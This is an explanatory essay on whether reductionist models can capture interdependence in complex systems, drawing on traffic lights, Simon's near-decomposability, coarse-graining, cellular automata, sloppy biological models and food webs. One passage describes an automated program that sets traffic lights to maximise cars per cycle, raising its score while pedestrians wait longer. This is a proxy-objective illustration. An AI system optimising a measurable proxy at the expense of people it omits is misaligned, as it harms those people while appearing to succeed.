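# Whether reductionist analysis can capture interdependence in complex systems

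## Reductionist analysis, interdependence and the positions in dispute

Reductionist analysis explains or predicts a whole from a finite description of its parts and their interactions. For example, an engineer can work out how much load a bridge can carry from the stiffness of its beams and joints, and an epidemiologist can compute the course of an outbreak from rates of contact and recovery. The approach has an excellent record in physics, chemistry and molecular biology. People have long disagreed about whether it also works for forests, brains and economies, where a change in one place seems to alter what happens everywhere else, and they often mean different things by the same words.

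### A street with two traffic lights

A street has two traffic lights, one after the other, and a queue of cars that lasts all morning. Each light lets 20 cars through per cycle, so 20 cars per cycle leave the far end. If a traffic engineer lengthens the green phase of only the first light so that 25 cars can pass it, the flow stays at 20, because the second light still passes only 20. If the engineer lengthens only the second light's green phase, the flow also stays at 20, because only 20 cars arrive there. If the engineer lengthens both, 25 cars per cycle get through.

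Parts of a system are interdependent when the effect of changing one depends on the state of the others. Extra green time at the first traffic light lets five more cars through if the second light also gets extra green time, and none otherwise. Someone who measured the effect of changing each light separately and added the results would get 0 + 0 = 0 and miss the five extra cars.

Reductionist analysis can still work on this street. If the first light can pass *a* cars per cycle and the second can pass *b*, the number that gets through is min(*a*, *b*), the smaller of the two. That formula uses only the parts and how they combine, and it is right in every case above. Adding up separate effects is also a reductionist model, but it works badly here, and much criticism of reductionism is aimed at models of this kind. Hendrycks (2024) warns in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* that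 complex systems defy conventional methods that examine components in isolation. That is true even of two traffic lights, but it doesn't settle how well a method works once it includes the interactions.

Two traffic lights are too few to make a complex system, but a city with a thousand of them, and drivers who change route when they hear about a jam, is complex because its many parts interact and their joint behaviour is not the sum of their separate behaviours. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) similarly gave a rough definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact "in a nonsimple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer the properties of the whole.

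Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith use a much more demanding notion of complexity than Herbert Simon's in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that they attribute to complex systems, including elements and boundaries that change over time, an energy supply that keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and chaos, meaning that small initial differences can grow into large ones. A successful model of something that is complex only in Herbert Simon's sense therefore need not count against Landgrebe and Smith.

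Disciplines also differ in what they mean by "complex", as Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) describe in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*. Physicists and modellers who call society complex mean that its overall features come from interactions and can't be inferred from the attributes of individual members. They keep the aims of reductionist science but use different methods, usually simulating the interactions. Anthropologists who call society complex mean that it is ambiguous and unstable, and that it produces something new whenever a scholar tries to define it. Agreement that society is complex therefore doesn't imply agreement about whether anyone could model it.

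### Three claims that share a name

"Reductionism" has the same problem. At least three separate claims go by that name:

- Wholes consist only of their parts. A forest is trees, fungi, animals, soil, water and air, with no further ingredient. Philosophers call this ontological reductionism; "composition" will do as a short name.
- Studying the parts is the best method for understanding the whole. This is advice about research (methodological reductionism), and it could be good advice in one field and poor advice in another.
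- Theories of wholes follow from theories of parts. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for example, follow to a good approximation from Newton's mechanics. This is theory reductionism, or "derivation" for short.

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) argues that even if a cell consists only of molecules, it does not follow that biology can be derived from chemistry. Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote that he "fully" accepted reductionism and thought that nearly all working scientists did too. But he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, the idea that someone who knows the fundamental laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe. On his account, chemistry obeys the laws of physics and molecular biology obeys the laws of chemistry, but each science still needs concepts and generalisations that the one below it does not supply.

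Anderson's simplest example is the ammonia molecule. Chemists draw it as a pyramid with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the tip and three positively charged hydrogens at the base, so one end is negative and the other positive. As a student, Anderson found this very strange, because in quantum mechanics a state that doesn't change in time must have the same symmetry as the laws that govern it, and a pyramid with charged ends lacks that symmetry. But the pyramid does change, because the nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, turning the molecule inside out about 30 billion times a second. The state that doesn't change is an equal combination of the pyramid and its inverse, and that combination has no charged ends.

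Heavier molecules invert more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide, which has twice the mass of ammonia, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and although theory implies that it must invert eventually, Anderson noted that nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. For sugar, which has about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect inversion. Every sugar molecule that a living organism makes spirals in the same direction and keeps doing so.

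The fundamental laws are the same throughout this series, and the ingredients differ only by some atoms, but the useful description changes. A physicist needs the symmetrical combination to describe ammonia, but can ignore it for sugar and treat the molecule as an object with a fixed handedness. The symmetrical laws do not determine that handedness by themselves, and Anderson describes them as "not repealed, but broken".

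Anderson found stronger cases in bigger systems. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity (the flow of current without resistance in some cold materials) for 30 years before anyone explained it. Similarly, a handful of particles whirling around each other has no well-defined shape, yet physicists made sense of some atomic nuclei only when they began to treat them as if they were large bodies shaped like a football or a plate. Anderson wrote that deriving this result from the laws with a computer would require solving a problem with infinitely many bodies and then applying the answer to a finite system.

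Anderson's cases are mostly evidence about discovery. Physicists eventually explained superconductivity using laws they already had, so they had lacked a concept, and the 30-year delay partly reflects the limits of physicists. Anderson expected synthesis to be "all but impossible", which stops short of ruling it out. He was also enthusiastic about analysis in the other direction, from wholes down to parts, and credited the reduction of genetics to biochemistry with giving biology a whole new aspect. His cases show that people with limited time and computing power may be unable to derive a whole's properties from the parts that compose it, but not that a whole has properties that its parts and their interactions don't determine.

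Philosophers call a property of a whole weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but is hard to infer from them. They call it strongly emergent if even a reasoner with unlimited time and computing power could not derive it from them. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. This drift is weakly emergent because a simulation of cars and following distances reproduces it. Anderson's examples are all weakly emergent.

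Herbert Simon also kept to the weak kind. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) quotes a 1996 chapter in which he endorsed reduction in principle while granting that inferring the whole from the parts is "often not even computationally feasible". In practice, he advised building a nearly independent theory for each level, then bridging theories that explain each level in terms of the one below. He had written in 1962 that someone could be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice.

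Even Landgrebe and Smith, who are far more pessimistic about models, assume that all complex systems obey the laws of physics. So these writers disagree about how hard weak emergence is, rather than about strong emergence. In particular, they disagree about whether better mathematics, more data or faster computers could overcome the difficulty.

### Which models, what target, how exactly

Whether reductionist analysis can capture interdependence still has no single answer, even with the terms defined. In *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, Pérez-Reche (2026) asks a narrower question, which is when a simpler model can replace one that contains higher-order interactions. These are joint effects of three or more parts that no sum of pairwise effects reproduces. His answer depends on which models are allowed as replacements, what the replacement must reproduce, and how exact the agreement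 must be. Anyone judging a model of a complex system needs to settle the same three things first.

Whether a model can capture the interdependence of the two traffic lights depends on which models are allowed. No sum of separate effects captures it, but a one-line formula does if the modeller may take a minimum. Pérez-Reche pays special attention to whether the simpler model may bring in extra variables, because an added go-between can sometimes turn one three-way effect into several two-way effects. It also matters which states of the system can occur. He gives the example of three elements that each take the value +1 or −1, with an energy that depends on the product of all three. If the values can vary freely, the formula describes a real three-way effect. If a constraint forces them to add up to 1, two of them are always +1 and one is always −1, so the product is −1 in every possible state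 and the three-way term is just a constant.

Analyses also differ in their target, which can be an exact path, a statistical pattern or the effect of an intervention. Jonathan Simon uses hurricanes to distinguish the first two. Perhaps nobody can model a particular hurricane now at sea well enough to predict its landfall to the minute and the square mile, but modellers can still simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. A sceptic who points to the failure to predict the exact landfall and an enthusiast who points to the realistic simulations may therefore both be right.

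A good fit to past data is weak evidence about an intervention that nobody has tried. Before the engineer changed anything, the street passed 20 cars in every cycle, so a model that always predicts 20 would have fit the whole record perfectly. It would also have been right about changing either light alone. It fails only when both lights change, which is the one case where the engineer stood to gain something. Pérez-Reche makes the related point that the less a model has to reproduce, the more easily a simple model succeeds and the less we learn from its success. For example, if a model only has to show that some transition is sudden, models with quite different mechanisms will pass.

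Tolerance, the amount of error in the target that the user can accept, depends on the decision. With both lights lengthened, the model that adds separate effects predicts 20 cars when the actual number is 25, an error of one fifth. A planner who only wants to know roughly how busy the street will be can accept that error. It is too large for someone deciding whether to pay for reprogramming both lights, because the five missing cars are the entire benefit.

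A system is reducible if a simpler model of a stated kind can replace the full one for a stated target and tolerance. Unless the kind of model, the target and the tolerance are specified, the claim that a model "captures the system" is too vague to check, and so is the claim that no model could.

A model can pass every one of these tests and still leave out something that people care about. Suppose the formula for the street predicts cars per cycle perfectly, whatever the settings. It contains nothing about people waiting to cross on foot, who get less time as the cars get more. Prediction error can't reveal this omission, and better predictions can't fix it, because pedestrians were never part of the target. The omission may do little harm while the person reading the model's output can also see the pavement. But if the city has a program set the lights to maximise cars per cycle, pedestrians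 will wait longer and the program's score will go up. Cars per cycle is then a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the city's residents want, and the pedestrians' waiting time is an omitted attribute.

### The positions

Landgrebe and Smith take the most sceptical view, that nobody can adequately model complex systems at all. They count a model as adequate if it predicts well enough for engineers to emulate the system in software. Their reasons are mathematical. One is that complex systems are non-ergodic, so averages over a system's possible states can't be used to predict the course it will take. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, a shorter statement of the view, they write that mathematics will only ever yield predictive models of "small portions of reality". The second edition of their book (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the conclusion that AI equal to human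 intelligence is impossible.

Others expect better computation and learning to close most of the gap. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary, non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern in nature. In a later interview, Manyika and Hassabis, he suggested a little more cautiously that "maybe in the limit" such computers could simulate or learn most natural systems.

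Herbert Simon held that whether reductionist analysis can capture interdependence depends on how the system is built. Many complex systems are hierarchies of subsystems, and analysis works when the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that the links within each subsystem are much stronger than the links between subsystems. A modeller can then study the subsystems almost separately.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about global catastrophic risk, is concerned more with objectives than with predictions. In a podcast conversation with Hagens about what happens when a powerful AI system optimises a list of metrics, he says that no definable list is the right one, however many items people add. Someone could accept both this and everything Hassabis conjectures, since a perfect model of nature would still not determine what to aim for.

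## Choosing the parts and the level of detail

Before writing any equations, a modeller has to decide what to treat as separate parts and what to average out. A model of a city's traffic could follow every driver, every street or only every district. Following every driver captures the most interdependence but needs the most data, and forecasting tomorrow's jams well may not require knowing who is in which car. One guide to the choice is Herbert Simon's condition that links within groups be much stronger than links between them, which anyone can check by hand for a small system.

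### Groups that settle inside first

Herbert Simon explained near-decomposability with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room are almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is about equally warm. In between, one thermometer per room is enough, because a second would show nearly the same reading.

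*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) represents a nearly decomposable system mathematically as a set of independent subsystems plus a small system with one variable for each subsystem. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost as if the others did not exist, while in the long run it depends on the others only through their averages.

Four rooms of equal size are enough to see this in numbers. Rooms A1 and A2 form one pair, and B1 and B2 form the other. Heat flows between two rooms in proportion to their temperature difference, with strength 1 within a pair and 0.01 between every two rooms of different pairs. If A1 also stands for the temperature of that room, and so on, then A1 changes per hour at the rate

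(A2 − A1) + 0.01 (B1 − A1) + 0.01 (B2 − A1).

The equation for A2 is the same with A1 and A2 swapped. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the B terms, and the difference A1 − A2 shrinks at 2.02 times its own size per hour. The link inside the pair contributes 2 of the 2.02, because one room cools while the other warms, and the cross-links contribute 0.02. Averaging over each pair instead cancels the flows inside the pairs, and the difference between the two averages shrinks at only 0.04 times its own size per hour.

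A temperature difference within a pair halves in about 21 minutes, and a difference between the pairs halves in about 17 hours. Suppose the rooms start at 26 and 22 degrees in the first pair and 18 and 14 in the second. Two hours later, the difference within each pair has fallen from 4 degrees to 0.07, while the difference between the pairs' averages has fallen only from 8 degrees to 7.4. From then on, a model with two temperatures, one for each pair, is nearly as accurate as a model with four.

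If the cross-links have strength 0.5 instead, the two rates become 3 and 2, and the half-lives are 14 and 21 minutes. By the time the rooms in a pair are within 0.07 degrees of each other, the pairs differ by only about half a degree. The two time scales are now too close for the pairs to act as units for long.

The same check works for bigger systems. *Structured networks and coarse-grained descriptions* (Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues, 2018) shows that for any fixed network of this kind, the decay rates are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the link strengths, which a computer can find directly. If there is a large gap between two successive rates, a smaller description will work after the fast differences have died out. In one of the paper's simulations, 300 nodes in three tightly knit groups soon behaved like three variables.

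Schaub and colleagues also simulated a social case, a karate club that split in two after a dispute. Each member's opinion drifted towards the opinions of the people they were connected to. The opinions first gathered into two clusters that matched the real split, and only later converged on one value. Schaub and colleagues warn against generalising from this club, but it shows that the groups in a cut don't have to be physical compartments.

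The averages can sometimes be predicted even when the time scales are no longer separate. With cross-links of 0.5, the two pair averages still follow an exact equation of their own, because all the cross-links are equal and the total heat flow therefore depends only on the averages. Schaub and colleagues give the general condition that every member of a group must have the same total link to each of the other groups. The two-temperature model would still predict the averages correctly, but not the temperature of a single room, since the rooms in a pair stay different for about as long as the pairs do.

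Even this can fail when the links are unequal. Suppose a single link of strength 2, between A1 and B1, replaces the four cross-links, and the pair averages are 24 and 16. Heat crosses at a rate of 24 if A1 is at 26 and B1 at 14, but at a rate of 8 if A1 is at 22 and B1 at 18. The averages are the same, so no formula that uses only the averages can give both rates. A modeller who finds this should redraw the groups, starting by putting A1 and B1 together, because their link is now the strongest in the building.

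With a single weak link of 0.04, the two flows also start out different, at 0.48 and 0.16, but after two hours the rooms within each pair have evened out and both flows are close to 0.3. Averages are therefore approximately sufficient when the links are weak, even if the links are uneven. The size of the error depends partly on the strongest coupling between groups. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, derived a way to estimate this error, which the modeller can then compare with the tolerance.

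### Why a gas needs no molecular paths

Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables, as the pair averages do on a small scale. The most successful example is probably the gas law, *pV = nRT*, which gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, its temperature and the amount of gas, without using the position or velocity of any molecule.

One reason is the large number of molecules. Pressure is the combined push of molecules hitting a wall, and the random variation in a sum of *N* independent contributions is about 1/√*N* of the total. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so the variation is roughly one part in 100 billion. The other reason is a separation of time scales, as in the building. Collisions spread energy among neighbouring molecules in a tiny fraction of a second, while the total energy in a closed container changes only as fast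 as heat gets through the walls.

Physicists use renormalisation to find out systematically which details still matter after such averaging. They group neighbouring parts into blocks, summarise each block, work out the rule the blocks follow, and repeat with larger blocks. Some parameters of the original rule matter less after every step, while others keep their influence.

For example, imagine two particles that wander along a row of sites. The first moves one site left or right at every step, with equal probability. The second stays where it is three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites, left or right with equal probability. After one step, the first particle has certainly moved and the second probably hasn't. But in both cases the average displacement is zero and the average squared displacement is 1 per step. After 100 steps, both particles have nearly the same bell-shaped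 distribution, with a standard deviation of 10 sites. It is therefore hard to tell which rule such particles followed from their final positions alone, and unnecessary to know the rule to predict where they end up.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this loss of detail in a similar model, where a particle can stay put or hop up to three sites either way, and each of the seven moves has its own probability. After one step, data on the particles' positions revealed all seven probabilities equally well. After many steps, the data mostly revealed the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their drift and their spread, while everything else about the hopping rule became harder and harder to detect.

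Machta and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 13-parameter version of the Ising model, in which small magnets on a grid point up or down and influence their neighbours. As they looked at an ever smaller fraction of the sites, two combinations of parameters kept their influence, one for the distance from the temperature at which the material becomes magnetic and one for the strength of the outside field. The simplification requires the observer to look at distances much larger than the spacing between magnets, but it doesn't require all fluctuations to be small, since at that temperature there are patches of aligned magnets of every size.

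Many different microscopic theories can therefore produce the same large-scale theory. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) notes that physicists often found the large-scale theory long before anyone had the microscopic one. A reductionist need not always start with the microscopic theory.

### A computer search for summaries

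In the cases so far, a person who understood the system chose the summary. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld had a computer search for summaries instead, using systems simple enough for exact answers. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. This gives eight neighbourhoods and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which researchers number from 0 to 255. Some rules produce patterns so intricate that the physicist Stephen Wolfram thought them computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the outcome without in effect running every step.

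Israeli and Goldenfeld cut the row into blocks of *N* cells and assigned each block a single coarse state. They accepted the result only if summarising the row and then running some coarse rule for one step gave exactly the same row as running the original rule for *N* steps and then summarising. The same coarse rule had to work for every possible starting row.

Rule 128 passes easily. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so a run of black cells loses one cell at each end per step. A block of two cells counts as black only if both cells are black. A run of eight black cells that fills four blocks shrinks in two steps to four cells, which fill two blocks. Summarising the original eight cells as four black blocks and then applying the same rule to the blocks for one step also leaves two black blocks.

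The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals, and Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that the search would succeed for these too with more computing power. The successes include Rule 146, which looks random in detail. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow the simple Rule 128. Another success is Rule 184, a toy model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the next space is free. Grouping its cells in pairs gives a three-state model whose states correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

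Rule 110 is the hardest test because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so some questions about its long-run behaviour have no general method of solution. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it, but with much less success. With blocks of six cells, they cut 64 block states to 63. With blocks of twelve, they dropped 1,131 of 4,096 states, about 28 per cent. These reductions remove only differences that have no lasting effect on the row, so the coarse version is as hard to predict as the original. They also reduced Rule 110 to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step. That works because the summary tracks only a pattern that Rule 110 can never produce after the start, and they described the predictable aspects it captures as trivial.

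A somewhat better case was a 14-state automaton that can simulate every other automaton. Its rule is partly specified, and one way of completing it allows a four-state description that tracks three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the rest.

In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) cites this work when he argues that irreducibility depends on the level of description and reflects a failure to find the right variables. The result for Rule 146 and the gas law support him. Rule 110 supports him much less, because the only predictable summary of it that Israeli and Goldenfeld reported contains almost no information. Their 240 successes show that these simple rules usually have a summary whose future can be predicted from the summary alone, but it may not include what somebody wants to predict. For example, a driver can't use a model of traffic jams to find out when one particular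 car will get through.

### Loose parameters and tight predictions

A modeller who keeps the details has to put a number on each one, and the data often don't determine those numbers. Suppose a commuter's log shows only that two stretches of road together take 30 minutes. A model that assigns them 10 and 20 minutes fits the log, and so does one that assigns them 25 and 5. Both predict tomorrow's travel time equally well, because it depends only on the sum. But if the city builds a five-minute bypass around the first stretch, the first model predicts a trip of 25 minutes and the second a trip of 10.

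Researchers call a model sloppy if its behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on many others. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues describe a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. It has 48 parameters, which its builders fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fitting, every parameter was uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The model still made usefully precise predictions of how the cells would behave under interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

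Gutenkunst and colleagues then tested 17 systems biology models, including that one, and all were sloppy. In 16 of them, changing the model's behaviour by a given amount took a parameter change over a thousand times larger in the least sensitive direction than in the most sensitive one.

Fitting all of a model's parameters together usually constrains its predictions more than measuring each parameter directly. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) explains that the errors in jointly fitted parameters are correlated and largely cancel in the prediction, as 10 + 20 and 25 + 5 both make 30. Errors in separate measurements are independent, so they don't cancel in this way. According to Gutenkunst and colleagues, even one imprecisely measured parameter can often ruin the predictions of a model whose other parameters are well known.

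Machta and colleagues see the same pattern in sloppy models as in the physics of diffusion and magnets, namely that a few combinations of microscopic parameters govern what an observer sees. This helps explain how people can predict complex systems they know only roughly. But while only a few quantities matter in diffusion at large scales, the sensitivities in the biological models fall off evenly over many powers of ten, with no clear line between parameter combinations that matter and those that don't. Sloppiness therefore explains why a detailed model can predict well, but the modeller may still not know which details to delete.

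### Signs of a wrong cut

The current values of a good set of summary variables are enough to predict their later values. To check this, the modeller can compare two occasions when all the summary variables had the same values. If what follows differs by more than measurement error and ordinary randomness allow, and the difference is associated with a detail the summary leaves out, that detail belongs in the model. The pair averages fail this test in the building with one strong link between A1 and B1. Another sign of a missing detail is that adding last week's values improves a forecast that should need only today's, because the earlier values then supply information that today's values lack.

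*Entrograms and coarse graining of dynamics on complex networks* (2017) notes that groups with a clear separation of time scales usually don't meet the exact condition for self-prediction. It also gives an example of a network where the groups that do meet the condition are not the slow ones. The modeller should therefore check both the separation of time scales and the condition for self-prediction.

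Another warning sign is that the fitted parameters shift when the model moves to a new setting. Castro, Vida and colleagues (2025), in *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting*, studied models that microbiologists use to infer which gut bacteria help or harm each other. In the generalised Lotka–Volterra model, the growth rate of species *i* is

*rᵢ* + Σⱼ *βᵢⱼ xⱼ*,

where *rᵢ* is its growth rate when alone and rare, *xⱼ* is the abundance of species *j*, and *βᵢⱼ* is the effect of *j* on *i*. A positive *βᵢⱼ* means that *j* helps *i*, and a negative one that it harms it. With *N* species the model has *N* + *N*² parameters. Castro and colleagues estimated that a typical abundance curve, which rises, perhaps peaks and then settles, holds at most five independent pieces of information however often someone samples it. With four species there are 20 parameters and at most 20 pieces of information.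 With ten species there are 110 parameters and 50 pieces.

They then simulated small communities with known interactions, added noise and tried to recover the interactions. With five species and about 0.1 per cent noise, they could expect to get the sign wrong for 5.5 of the 25 interactions. With four species and 1 per cent noise, they could expect to get 1.8 of 16 wrong. The fitted curves still followed the data well, so nobody could have spotted the errors from the fit. In a separate test on noiseless data, they could delete six of a four-species model's 20 parameters with little loss, but when they covered a longer period, the inferred parameters changed, and so did the ones they could delete.

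Castro and colleagues offer these results as counterexamples to a common practice rather than a general proof, and their test cases had fairly smooth curves. Still, a wrong sign is serious if the model is used to choose an intervention. A doctor who removes a bacterium because the model lists it as a competitor of a useful species may be removing something that species needs.

Shifting parameters alone don't prove that the cut is wrong. In a sloppy model, they may shift because the data never determined them. So the modeller should check whether the model fitted in one setting predicts the target in another. If it does, the poorly determined parameters are tolerable for that target. If it doesn't, the model probably lacks something that matters in the new setting. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) found in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy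 Systems* that which mechanisms matter varies between experiments, so a new experiment can bring an omitted mechanism into play and leave the model unable to fit. *Sloppiness*, a later study of model assessment, reports that uncertainty estimates for sloppy models can be unreliable, so the model's error bars may not reveal the problem.

### Systems without separated scales

Critics can accept all of this for gases but doubt that it applies to forests, brains or societies. Machta and colleagues themselves write that in many sciences a distinction between scales "cannot always be made", and that the systematic methods of physics don't apply in those cases. Animals, populations and habitats may all change within the same few years, and a single traffic bulletin can link every district of a city at once.

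Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect separated scales. He argued that complex things evolve much faster if they can form from stable sub-assemblies, so the complex things that exist should mostly be hierarchies. His examples included molecules, whose atoms are held together by strong chemical bonds while much weaker forces act between molecules, and firms, where people deal mostly with their own department. But according to an introduction to a later reprint of his paper, real systems are not neatly nested like Russian dolls. They have cross-cutting connections, and Simon only hoped that these were less important.

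I think the objection is right about the evolutionary argument, which explains why sub-assemblies would exist but not why the links between them would stay weak.

Simon himself conceded that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. In his account of the economy, each price depends mainly on a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to most industries. He added that people might be largely unable to observe or understand important systems that have no hierarchy. If so, the long list of nearly decomposable systems in science partly reflects which systems scientists have been able to study.

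A modeller can often decide this for a particular system from its decay rates and the test of self-prediction, but not from general arguments. In the four-room building, the ratio of the fast rate to the slow one was about 50 with weak cross-links and 1.5 with strong ones. A modeller who finds a ratio near 1.5 can try other groups, keep more variables, or settle for a target that the averages do predict. If none of these works, the modeller is left with simulating the parts in detail.

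### When detail obscures the system

*Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) examines the drawbacks of detailed simulation in cell biology. Whole-cell models, such as a 2012 simulation of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* and a 2026 simulation of a cell with a minimal genome, follow individual kinds of molecule through a complete cell cycle. They have thousands of uncertain parameters, many borrowed from related organisms or other experimental conditions. Gelens and colleagues grant that these models integrate data, expose gaps in measurement and may predict well. But if many different parameter settings reproduce the same behaviour, a good match is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, even though this sloppiness helps with forecasting.

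The cell cycle in frog embryos has been modeled at two levels of detail. A detailed model has five variables and 13 free parameters, and it represents the reactions that make a cell switch abruptly into division. A reduced model replaces those reactions with a response curve that experimenters measured directly, which leaves two variables and three free parameters. The two models produce similar oscillations.

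Gelens and colleagues then asked how fast a key protein, cyclin B, could be made and broken down to fit a cycle of about 40 minutes. The detailed model allowed a much wider range of rates, because changes in its internal reactions could compensate for changes in those two rates. The reduced model gave a narrower range because the measured curve left less room for compensation. More measurements could also have constrained the detailed model, so the reduced model's advantage comes from matching the level of detail to the data.

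A model runs into trouble when its free parameters multiply faster than the data, which a large number of parts does not cause by itself. Gelens and colleagues praise simulations of the cell's internal skeleton that contain hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins, because a few rules govern all of them and experimenters can often measure the parameters separately.

Castro and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion for ecology. They doubt that adding resources or joint effects of several species to their equations would help without new kinds of data, and they want ecologists to look for large-scale variables that describe microbial communities as temperature and pressure describe gases. Their criticism can be accepted before anyone finds such variables, but their proposal is still a research programme, and the variables may not exist for every community.

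Gelens and colleagues recommend keeping several models of the same system at different levels of detail and checking what each addition contributes. For the frog embryo, the three-parameter model is better for studying how the production of cyclin B affects the length of the cycle. But it can't explain where the switch comes from, and it would be the wrong choice for predicting the effect of a drug that acts on the reactions behind the switch, because the drug could change the curve built into the model.

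## Checking for indirect and joint effects

A modeller can choose suitable parts, correctly measure every link between pairs of them, and still be wrong about how the whole system behaves. One part can affect another indirectly, through a third, so its total effect can differ from its direct effect, sometimes even in sign. Several parts can also have a joint effect that the links between pairs don't capture. Accounting for indirect effects mostly requires arithmetic and precise measurement, while joint effects may require a different model or different variables.

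### Three species and one uncertain sign

Suppose species 1 harms species 2 and species 2 harms species 3, each with strength 0.8, and species 1 also harms species 3 directly, with strength *c*. Each species regulates itself with strength 1, so a surplus of one unit shrinks at a rate of one unit per year if nothing else changes.

A conservation programme now keeps species 1 one unit above its usual level. Species 2 settles 0.8 units below its usual level, where its self-regulation balances the extra harm from species 1. Species 3 suffers 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 less harm from species 2 but *c* more from species 1, so its level changes by 0.64 − *c* in the long run.

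If ecologists estimate *c* at 0.6 ± 0.1, species 3 could be anywhere from 0.14 units above its usual level to 0.06 below. They know that the direct link is harmful and roughly how strong it is, but not whether species 3 will gain or lose. To know which, they would need to reduce the error from 0.1 to below 0.04, even if both values of 0.8 were exact.

A short experiment can also give the wrong sign for the long-term effect. If *c* is 0.5, species 3 is 0.15 units below its usual level after one year, returns to that level after about two and a half years, and ends up 0.14 units above it. This happens because the direct harm begins at once, while the relief comes only as species 2 declines.

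For larger communities, ecologists put the direct effects into a matrix *A*, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the effect of species *j* on the growth of species *i*. If a stable community receives a small, sustained push *p*, its long-run abundances change by −*A*⁻¹*p*. In the example, the entry for the effect of species 1 on species 3 is −*c* in *A* and 0.64 − *c* in −*A*⁻¹. When self-regulation has strength 1 and the links are weak enough, each entry of −*A*⁻¹ is the sum of all routes from one species to another, where each route counts as the product of its links.

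Routes can also form loops, which make errors grow. Suppose two species harm each other with strength 0.8, and someone boosts the growth of one by one unit per year. The other falls by 0.8/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.2 units. With a strength of 0.9, the fall would be 4.7 units. Overestimating the strength by one eighth therefore more than doubles the predicted fall.

### How often food webs are this uncertain

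The ecologist Peter Yodzis applied this calculation to models of real food webs in 1988. He knew who ate whom but not how strongly the species affected one another, so he drew plausible strengths at random and inverted the resulting matrices. The direction of many long-run responses depended on which strengths he drew. If real communities are like this, two careful field experiments on the same species at different sites can give opposite results.

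Later simulations by Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, confirmed that even fairly small communities, with only about 25 pairwise interactions, require very good estimates of interaction strengths. But even poor estimates gave more certainty on average than the signs alone. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* adds that ecologists don't need to measure every element equally well, and develops a method for deciding which ones to measure most carefully. In the three-species case, an error of 0.1 in *c* is serious if *c* is near 0.64, but doesn't change the sign if *c* is near 0.1.

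Some properties of a community can be predicted from much cruder measurements. According to *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths*, order-of-magnitude estimates predict fairly well whether a community is stable and whether it amplifies a small shock before recovering. Neither calculation requires inverting the matrix, so small errors aren't magnified in the same way. An ecologist may therefore know that a lake will recover from a disturbance without knowing which fish would benefit from a permanent change.

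Iles and Novak report in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically-Constrained Food Webs* that adding links makes prediction easier in model food webs where body size constrains the interactions. Yodzis's result is therefore better evidence about food webs whose interaction strengths are only loosely known than about complexity in general.

In some networks, the signs of the direct links are enough to determine the direction of the net effects. Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, show that this is true of stable communities whose species form two groups, with only helpful links within each group and only harmful links between them. Every indirect route then pushes in the same direction as the direct link. A community where all interactions are mutually beneficial meets the condition with a single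 group. The three species above fail it because all three links are harmful, and any food web containing a predator and its prey fails it because the predator benefits from the prey but harms it.

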